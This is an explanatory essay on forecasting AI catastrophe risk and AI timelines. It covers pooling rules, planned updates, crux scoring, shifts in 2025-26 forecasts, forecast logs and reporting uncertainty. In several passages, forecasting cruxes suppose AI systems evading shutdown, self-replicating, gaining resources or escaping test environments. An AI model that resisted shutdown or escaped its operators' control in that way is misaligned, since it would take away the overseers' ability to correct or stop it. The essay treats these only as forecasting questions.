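Mei can't tell which camp is right, and she wants one number for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 2023 project ended with medians of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling, and the two most common rules give very different results.

Arithmetic mean: (20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 = 10.1%

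Geometric mean of odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that only one camp understands the situation and that each is equally likely to be the one. Mei used this method to mix her three models of AI progress. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks both camps weighed roughly the same evidence but made errors in opposite directions, which multiplied or divided the odds.

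| Concerned | Sceptical | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |

The table shows that the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the higher figure. The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If Mei replaces the sceptics' median with their lowest final estimate, 0.0001%, her answer falls from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero.

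The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same result whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose both camps learn something three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean becomes 4.9% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 21.6% if the camps update first and 25.1% if Mei pools first. To remove this inconsistency, she would have to give more weight to the camp that found the news less surprising.

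However, the geometric mean can change when somebody splits an outcome into parts. Suppose two forecasters both put catastrophe at 20%. One divides this into 19% for AI pursuing its own goals and 1% for human misuse, and the other does the reverse. If Mei takes geometric means for the two kinds of catastrophe and for no catastrophe, then scales them to sum to 100%, the total for catastrophe is only 9.8%, while the arithmetic mean is still 20%.

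Some evidence supports working with odds. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Ville Satopää and colleagues, 2014) tests a method that averages forecasts in log odds and then pushes the result away from 50%. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the method beat several widely used alternatives. The push helps when people started near 50% and each has different evidence, because the average is then too close to 50%. It would be a mistake for Ana and Ben, who started at 10%, because it would lower their 25% when it should rise.

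The arithmetic mean's Brier score is mathematically guaranteed to be no worse than the average of the individual forecasters' Brier scores. But Mei can't use this guarantee, or a track record on geopolitical questions, to decide how to combine one group's forecast of 20% with another's of 0.12%. Over many such cases, the arithmetic mean would get a better log score than the geometric mean only if more than about 5% of the events happened, so she needs a view about the risk before she can choose a rule for estimating it.

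The median of everybody's forecasts can conceal a split between two camps. Among the 22 participants in the 2023 project, the middle two forecasts were 2% and 2.4%, so the overall median was 2.2%, but most participants' forecasts were far from that. A median can also depend heavily on who takes part. If 51 people say 20% and 50 people say 0.12%, the median is 20%, but if two of the 51 drop out, it falls to 0.12%. Dropouts are a problem in practice, because the 2022 tournament lost a much larger share of its experts than of its superforecasters. When a group is split, readers need the size and median of each camp as well as any pooled figure.

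### Planning an update before the news arrives

A forecaster can work out in advance how she should respond to an event that may never happen. Lena gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI will evade its operators' attempts to shut it down in the next few years, and that this would raise her credence to 20%. Her average future credence has to equal her present one, so the credence she should hold if no AI does this, x, must satisfy

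0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × x = 10%

which gives x = 5.7%.

Lena's figures imply that the event has a 60% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 27% chance if it isn't, a ratio of 2.25. The chance that the event doesn't happen is then 40% if a catastrophe is coming and 73% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.55. Several years without the event therefore lower the odds of a catastrophe, but by a smaller factor than the event would raise them.

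Forecasters can easily plan for alarming news and forget to plan for years without it. If Lena intends to stay at 10% when nothing happens, her average future credence is 13%, so she should hold 13% today.

Joseph Carlsmith's essay *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023) describes a common way of breaking this rule. Systems such as GPT-4 made the danger feel more real to Carlsmith, although he had long expected roughly that kind of progress. Seeing something you expected shouldn't change your credence much, but people's gut feelings respond to what they can see now, while their earlier forecasts were abstract. Carlsmith argues that anyone who expects to be worried once advanced AI arrives should be correspondingly worried now.

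The rule also means that a sceptic can't coherently expect to become much more alarmed. If her credence is 1% and she thinks it would probably rise to 50% once AI ran most large companies, she must either think AI is very unlikely to run them or raise her credence now. Likewise, a concerned forecaster who expects his fears to look exaggerated in ten years should already be less afraid.

A credence can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Lena has a 70% chance of moving down a little and a 30% chance of moving up a lot. The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't arrived yet. Her median is always about 13 and a half years away, so every year without AGI moves it a year later. She hasn't made a mistake, even though her dates alone make it look as if she keeps correcting the same one.

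### Scoring a crux

Participants in FRI's 2023 project did the same exercise as Lena for dozens of possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each participant could expect the answer to a crux to improve her log score on the catastrophe question. They divided that by the improvement she could expect from learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. They chose a logarithmic score because they think a change in probability from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

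Lena's crux would score about 7%, which is roughly typical of a participant's best question. The median participant's best question scored 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

An alarming event can still score badly as a crux if it is unlikely. The median sceptic's credence in an existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if, by 2030, AI had killed large numbers of people in one incident and even more in another. But that sceptic gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so learning whether it happened would probably not change their credence. Such events are more useful as warning signs than as cruxes.

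FRI's second score measured whether learning the answer to a question would bring two particular people's forecasts closer together. The best question by this measure was whether evaluators will find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. It was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the score with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

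| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators conclude this | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Credence if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Credence if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

FRI weighted the two possible gaps by pooling Blake's and Yael's chances with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22%. It reports that the gap should shrink by about 1.2 percentage points on average, but the figures in the table give 1.0. FRI seems to have calculated a 5.35% reduction on its logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in percentage points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

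Yael shouldn't expect even this much convergence. By her own probabilities, her credence after the answer still averages 22.9%, and the gap still averages 22.7 points. Blake thinks a positive finding is less likely, so he expects her credence to fall to 21.1% on average. The narrowing he expects comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is.

The same calculation can show that a gap is likely to widen. Riley, a concerned participant, put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. He would lower it to 15% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, and raise it to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic Claire put it at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Riley gave the researchers' change of mind a 20% chance and Claire gave it only 1%, so both thought the gap would probably widen.

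These scores depend on people knowing how they would react, and there are signs that they often don't. The concerned participants' median credence in catastrophe if the increasingly deadly incidents happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments were paying more attention.

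It may also be unreasonable to hope for a crux that would settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) points out that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already. But better questions can still be found. A later FRI project used structured interviews with experts to write questions about AI. Eight superforecasters' answers implied that the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result is promising but tentative, because the sample was so small.

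Most of the 2023 cruxes are due to resolve in 2030, and it isn't clear that any has an official answer yet. A crux could resolve positively before then, but the criteria are strict. The replication question requires evaluators to conclude that AI has all three abilities, so escaping from a test environment alone would not be enough. Another question requires an enforced international agreement to pause AI research for at least six months, so calls for slower development would not count.

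The question about US economic growth is on track to resolve negatively. Growth was below 3% in both 2024 and 2025, so it would have to average more than 4.4% from 2026 to 2030 to reach the 4% average the question requires. But the median participant in each camp considered this question, along with five others, completely uninformative about catastrophe.

### Why forecasts moved between 2025 and 2026

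Forecasts about AI have changed considerably since the summer of 2025. A published forecast can change because forecasters have new evidence, the question's meaning has changed, or different people are answering it.

LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 is the easiest case to interpret. Experts' answers rose by 0.20 on Silver's scale and superforecasters' by 0.39, compared with 0.07 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, so new recruits can't explain the rise in those two groups.

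The typical superforecaster's view of AI changed more than these averages suggest. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, as the most likely level for AI. By spring 2026, their most common choice was "technology of the century", the level of electricity. The share of experts who considered that level most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

Some of the movement is probably noise. In the matched group, 15% of people (about 40) raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) lowered theirs by more than one level. Tossing a fair coin 69 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time, so the case for a real change also depends on the many smaller increases. FRI could estimate the noise by asking the same people twice in one week.

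The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030. By the end of the year, his median for the slightly easier "automated coder" was early 2032, partly because the group had replaced its old model, which left out the tendency of research to get harder. The forecasters could have made this correction to their reasoning without any news about AI.

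The AI Futures Project then moved Lifland's median back to mid-2030 and Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its explanation is a helpful example because it lists several kinds of reasons.

- **New data.** METR had tested Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their time horizons continued the fast trend that began in 2024.
- **A new measuring instrument.** METR had revised its set of test tasks, and the trend was faster on the revised version. Together with the new data and further analysis, this led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5.
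- **A new judgement.** Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, at 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months.
- **Other people's opinions.** Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research even sooner than the group did.

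The last two reasons may add less evidence than they seem to. Opus 4.6's test results also went into the trend, so if they were part of what impressed Kokotajlo, he counted some evidence twice. Company researchers who repeat an old prediction provide little new evidence, because they might well have repeated it even if their work wasn't going as planned. The group says it doesn't give their claims much weight.

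In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. It had also clarified the question. Some of its forecasters had previously allowed for the chance that governments or companies would slow AI down, and others hadn't. All of them now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. This change would move the date earlier for any forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown, even if they had learned nothing new about AI.

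Kokotajlo was more confident partly because the group's three extrapolation methods had produced nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that these choices may have been biased towards dates its members already believed.

On Metaculus, the community's forecast for AGI also moved later during 2025. Anyone can join or stop updating, and the site gives recent forecasts more weight, so its median can move even if no forecaster changes her mind. That makes it harder to interpret than a matched panel's median. The site's main AGI question also requires a system that can assemble a model car, so bad news about robots could push the forecast later even if AI were improving rapidly at office work.

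| Forecast | Direction | Same question? | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, summer 2025 to spring 2026 | Larger impact | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, during 2025 | Later | No, the milestone became slightly easier | Mostly |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Earlier | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Slightly earlier | No, it now excludes deliberate slowdowns | One person added |
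| Metaculus, during 2025 | Later | Yes | No |

Well-known individuals followed the same pattern. Among a group who had published dates for AGI more than once, most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, and nearly everyone who changed in 2025 moved later. All those who changed between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. These changes are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be, because the forecasters were reacting to the same AI releases and reading each other's posts. The reversals also suggest that some of them overreacted to a few months of news.

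### Keeping a forecast log

A forecaster can't check any of this in her own thinking if she remembers only her latest number. A simple log is enough.

1. Write the question in full, with its date, its judge and its assumptions.
2. Record a credence and the main reasons for it before looking at anybody else's forecast.
3. Choose one or two cruxes. For each, write down the chance that it happens, the credence to hold if it does and the credence to hold if it doesn't. Check that they average out to today's credence.
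4. Review the forecast on fixed dates, such as every three months, as well as after major news. Otherwise the quiet periods that should lower a credence never prompt a review.
5. Label every change as new evidence, corrected reasoning, other people's opinions or a changed question. If the question changes, start a new forecast and keep the old one going.
6. Add some questions that resolve within a year, and score them.

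Mei's log might look like this for the question "Will a majority of a named expert panel agree by the end of 2050 that AI has been transformative?"

| Entry | Credence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January | 56% | First estimate, from her three models |
| April | 71% | New evidence: recent AI results, which she thinks were three times as likely if trends continue |
| July | 71% | No change. She starts a separate forecast, at 76%, that assumes nobody pauses AI development for long |
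| October | 66% | Other people's opinions: a specialist with a good record says 40%, and she has no independent reason to dismiss him |

Without the July note, she might later remember going from 71% to 76% and think she had become more confident about the technology.

After several years, she can check her entries for two faults, even before the question resolves. If nearly all the changes have been in one direction, she may be reacting too slowly to new evidence, and she should ask where she expects the next few entries to be. If the credence keeps swinging back and forth, she may be reacting too strongly.

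*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to measure the swings. If a person starts at a credence of p and updates correctly, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). For someone who starts at 10%, the limit is 0.09. The squares of twenty swings between 10% and 20% add up to 0.20, more than twice that limit. One real surprise can also push the total over the limit, so exceeding it is only a reason to reread the log's entries. The squares of Mei's changes so far add up to 0.025, and her limit is about 0.25.

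## Reporting wide uncertainty and acting on it

Mei initially estimates a 34% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035 and a 24% chance that it won't arrive this century. Her friends want her to name a year, and she has to plan the next ten years of her career without knowing when it will arrive.

### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates instead of asking whether short or long timelines are correct. Informed people have disagreed for years, and anyone with a narrow range has to assume that most people whose estimates fall outside it are wrong. Ord adds that many famous forecasters have wide ranges.

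Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with the year 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Ord thinks "no idea when" undersells this forecast but summarises it better than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, so Kokotajlo's figures would be different today.

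Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* objected that these two conditions could be met years apart, and one thought he should have narrowed his range. Ord keeps the loose definition because he wants to estimate the deadline for useful work on AI, and no precise milestone matches it. The loose definition is reasonable for planning, but it would make his forecast hard to score.

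In the Forethought essay, Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. Even a book, which takes about five years to have much influence, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, because Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI.

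If transformative AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed public opinion. Ord therefore advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge today, and not to make predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happened by 2030.

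### Working as if arrival were near

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees that the range of dates is wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. He gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks work does more good if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse tends to be less true.

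Ord accepts some of this, including that early work is neglected. But he points out that a slow project can lose half its expected value to the risk that AI arrives early and still be the better choice if its benefits would be ten times as large. He also thinks people should specialise. A community needs somebody preparing for each plausible date, but a person with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years doesn't have to give it up to hedge against early arrival.

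In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. He imagined a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The mayor needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and she should start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it doesn't. She can't choose the later date just because some experts find it credible, and she can't wait for the experts to agree, since they may not do so until the volcano erupts.

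### How precise a credence has to be

Suppose Mei can choose between a quick project to write emergency plans for governments and a slow one to build a new research field. She scores how much good each would do.

| | Transformative AI by the end of 2035 | Not by then |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 6 | 2 |
| Slow project | 0 | 6 |

At her 34% credence, the quick project is worth 0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 2 = 3.36 on average and the slow one is worth 0.66 × 6 = 3.96, so she should choose the slow project. If p is her credence, the quick project is worth 10p − 4 more than the slow one, so she should choose it if her credence is above 40%. With her credence raised to 50% by the AI results, the quick project would be worth 4 and the slow one 3.

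She doesn't need to know whether 34% should be 31% or 37%, because the slow project is better in either case. Precision matters more near 40%, but mistakes there do little harm. If the right credence is 41% and she chooses the slow project, she loses only 0.1.

Owen faces the same choice, but he can only say that his credence is between 5% and 20%. The slow project wins by 5.7 to 2.2 at the bottom of that range and by 4.8 to 2.8 at the top, so narrowing the range would not change his decision.

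The scores can matter more than the credence. If Greenblatt is right that work does more good when AI arrives early, Mei might raise the quick project's score from 6 to 12, and her choice would then flip at a credence of 25%. If she instead thinks the research field could grow as large as Ord hopes and raises the slow project's score from 6 to 12, her choice would flip at 62.5%. She would probably learn more from spending an afternoon on those scores than from reading about timelines for another month.

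### Should anyone state a probability of extinction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify it to them, they argue, and a forecaster's guess is not a justification. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden particular people and companies, who could reasonably ask how a forecaster arrived at an estimate of, say, 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as research.

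Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an insurer can draw on thousands of similar drivers, but someone forecasting extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global famine, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause one, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only today's AI.

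That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record can't show whose judgement to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, and the second does too, except that she never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

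These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one in a hundred of those questions is about an event less likely than 1%. If they answered the same questions, all about events that rare, 1,000 to 2,000 questions would be enough under the log score. So the problem is less hopeless than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions about rare disasters, let alone about disasters resembling an AI takeover.

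Molly Hickman, who then worked for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that these critics of numerical estimates make forecasts too. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and she asked by how much. They also want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates", and she asked which range. On this view, people who refuse to give numbers still use them but leave them unstated.

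A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's output. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.02%, so a government that accepts these assumptions but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower. The government also doesn't need to choose between the tournament's median extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%, because the rule is worth its cost at either.

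Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody knows the rule would halve the risk. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the effects of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. If they are right, the government should worry less about the probability of catastrophe and more about what the rule would do. But this uncertainty applies to their own claims too. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their 2024 essay, asked how they could be so sure that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can forecast it.

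Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, as one of Hickman's examples shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a current estimate of at least one in a hundred thousand, ten times her starting figure. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if the sceptic had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that an attack would worry her.

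None of this fully answers the argument about justification. Mei can act on her best guess because the decision is about her own career. A government that wants to ban something needs reasons that people with other guesses can examine. The probability is useful mainly as a summary of those reasons.

### Giving a range of credences

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the person giving it knows. For example, your probability of heads is 50% both for a coin you know is fair and for one you know is biased in an unknown direction. He thinks anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number should ask.

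Other philosophers and statisticians think the credence itself should reflect the difference. They represent a person's state of mind with a set of probabilities, which they call an imprecise credence, instead of a single probability. Owen's 5–20% is an example if he means that no figure in that range seems better supported than the others. An 80% interval for a date is different because it comes from a single precise distribution.

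With an imprecise credence, people can show that they have too little evidence for an exact figure. Mei could use one to report the range between the two camps in the 2023 project, from 0.12% to 20%, without choosing a pooling rule. Imprecise credences can also explain some common choices. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single credence about the unknown urn explains both preferences, because if red is less than 50% likely there, black must be more than 50% likely.

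Wide uncertainty becomes difficult when somebody has to act on it. When Mei tried different weights for her three models, her credence in arrival by 2035 ran from 17% to 52%. If she adopts that whole range, the slow project is better at the low end and the quick one is better at the high end, so she needs a further rule to choose between them. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that people judge each option by its lowest average value anywhere in the range. The quick project's lowest value is 2.68, at 17%, and the slow project's is 2.88, at 52%, so she would choose the slow one. Under a more permissive rule, either choice is fine because each is best somewhere in the range, so that rule doesn't help her decide.

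Adam Elga showed in 2010 that cautious rules can also make people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose Mei's range is 10% to 80%. One bet pays her $15 if transformative AI arrives by 2035 and costs her $10 if it doesn't. Another pays her $15 if it doesn't arrive by then and costs her $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees her $5. But if she judges each bet separately by its worst average result, she refuses both, because the first loses $7.50 on average at 10% and the second loses $5 at 80%. With any single credence, she would accept at least one of them. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that she should plan for both bets together. That works if she knows both are coming, but then her choice about the second has to depend on what she did about the first.

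Ranges of credences can also be hard to update. If Owen sees evidence that is three times as likely if AI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't, his range moves from 5–20% to 14–43%. But suppose someone knows nothing and so starts with the full range from 0% to 100%. Ordinary evidence never moves a credence of 0% or 100%, so her range will stay the same whatever such evidence she sees. She has to rule out the extremes before she can learn anything. Using a range doesn't free Owen from false precision either, since he still has to explain why his is 5–20% and not 4–23%.

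A range is therefore a good way to show how firmly someone holds a view, but a poor guide to action without a decision rule. Owen's range is enough for his choice of project, while Mei's isn't.

### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision-making starts with possible plans and looks for futures in which they would fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts first list possible plans and measures of success. They simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, without deciding how likely each future is, and identify the conditions in which it does badly. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding a signal that would trigger a switch to a different approach, and test it again. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method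 to plan for a changing climate.

Mei can do this on a small scale. If she can divide her time freely and half the effort does half the good, spending 60% of her time on the quick project and 40% on the slow one is worth 3.6 whether AI arrives early or late.

| Plan | Arrives by 2035 | Doesn't | Average at 34% | Average at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 6 | 2 | 3.36 | 2.4 |
| Slow | 0 | 6 | 3.96 | 5.4 |
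| 60% quick, 40% slow | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

With the mixed plan she no longer needs a credence, and at 34% the plan is worth only 0.36 less than the slow project. But if the right credence is 10%, the difference is 1.8, a third of the slow project's value. Many projects also can't be divided like this. Two-fifths of a book, for example, is usually worth nothing. This is one reason Ord prefers to have different people plan for different dates.

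Analysts also bring probabilities back in when they decide which futures to include. No plan would survive every conceivable disaster, and leaving out the far-fetched ones means judging them unlikely. This choice can determine the answer, even though it looks like a technical detail. In the July interview, Ord listed choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, among the common mistakes about AI timelines. Somebody who spent five years on a book that AI made obsolete would feel foolish, but writing it may still have been the right choice.

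Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar for AI policy in their 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They list measures they expect to help whatever happens, such as more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support these measures for different reasons, which is the most useful part of the proposal.

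Narayanan and Kapoor also propose encouraging companies to release models openly. They think this would spread power and strengthen defences if AI develops like other technologies, but they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether to take that risk depends on how likely superintelligence is, so we can't clearly answer one of the questions the two sides most disagree about by looking for robust policies.

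Englander noticed a related gap in their 2024 essay. It asked for policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, but he thought they should also have to help if the risk is high.

### Reporting the forecast

Forecasters who avoid numbers usually rely on words, which different readers interpret very differently. A 1951 US intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

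Defining probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The UN's climate panel publishes a guide in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In a 2009 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people who read the panel's sentences tended to interpret the phrase as a considerably lower probability, even with the guide in front of them. In a later study in 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number appeared beside the phrase in the sentence.

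Numbers don't remove the problem entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower. A forecaster can help readers by adding a comparison. For example, 15% is close to the chance of rolling a six with one die.

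Ranges can mislead too. In experiments published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that some people treat every value in a range as equally likely, while others assume the middle is most likely. Adding a best estimate made people more likely to favor the middle. That would be wrong for most AI forecasts, which have a long tail of late dates, so it is safer to give the chance that transformative AI arrives by each of several dates.

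Some forecasters worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. These statistics were estimates of present facts, and readers may react differently to forecasts for 2050.

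A useful report of a long-run forecast contains five things.

1. The definition of the event, and who will judge whether it has happened.
2. The probability by several dates, including the chance that it never happens, and the 80% interval.
3. The conditions, such as whether the forecast allows for a deliberate pause.
4. The main reasons, including the strongest one for expecting something different.
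5. What would change the credence, and by roughly how much.

Mei's first estimate might look like this in a newspaper that followed these rules:

> Mei gives a 34% chance that by the end of 2035 AI will have changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, in the judgement of most members of a named expert panel. She puts the chance at 11% by 2030, 56% by 2050 and 76% by 2100. Her 80% interval runs from about 2030 to some time after 2100. These figures allow for the possibility that governments or companies pause development. She expects an early date if current trends continue and AI speeds up its own research, and a late one if money or chips run short or today's methods lack something essential. Evidence that is three times as likely if trends continue as if they don't would raise her 34% to about 50%. Equally strong evidence against trends continuing would lower it to about 21%.

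Another newspaper might print "AI will transform the world by 2045, forecaster says". Mei's median is in the mid-2040s, so the headline has some basis, but it presents an even chance as a certainty. Many readers would also expect the change around 2045, although she gives only a 22% chance that it comes between 2036 and 2050. She thinks it is more likely to come before 2036 than in that period, and twice as likely to come after 2050 or not at all.

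The headline would also go out of date. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls recording a video about why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already moving the other way. A reader of the longer report could check whether later news was the kind Mei had said would change her mind.
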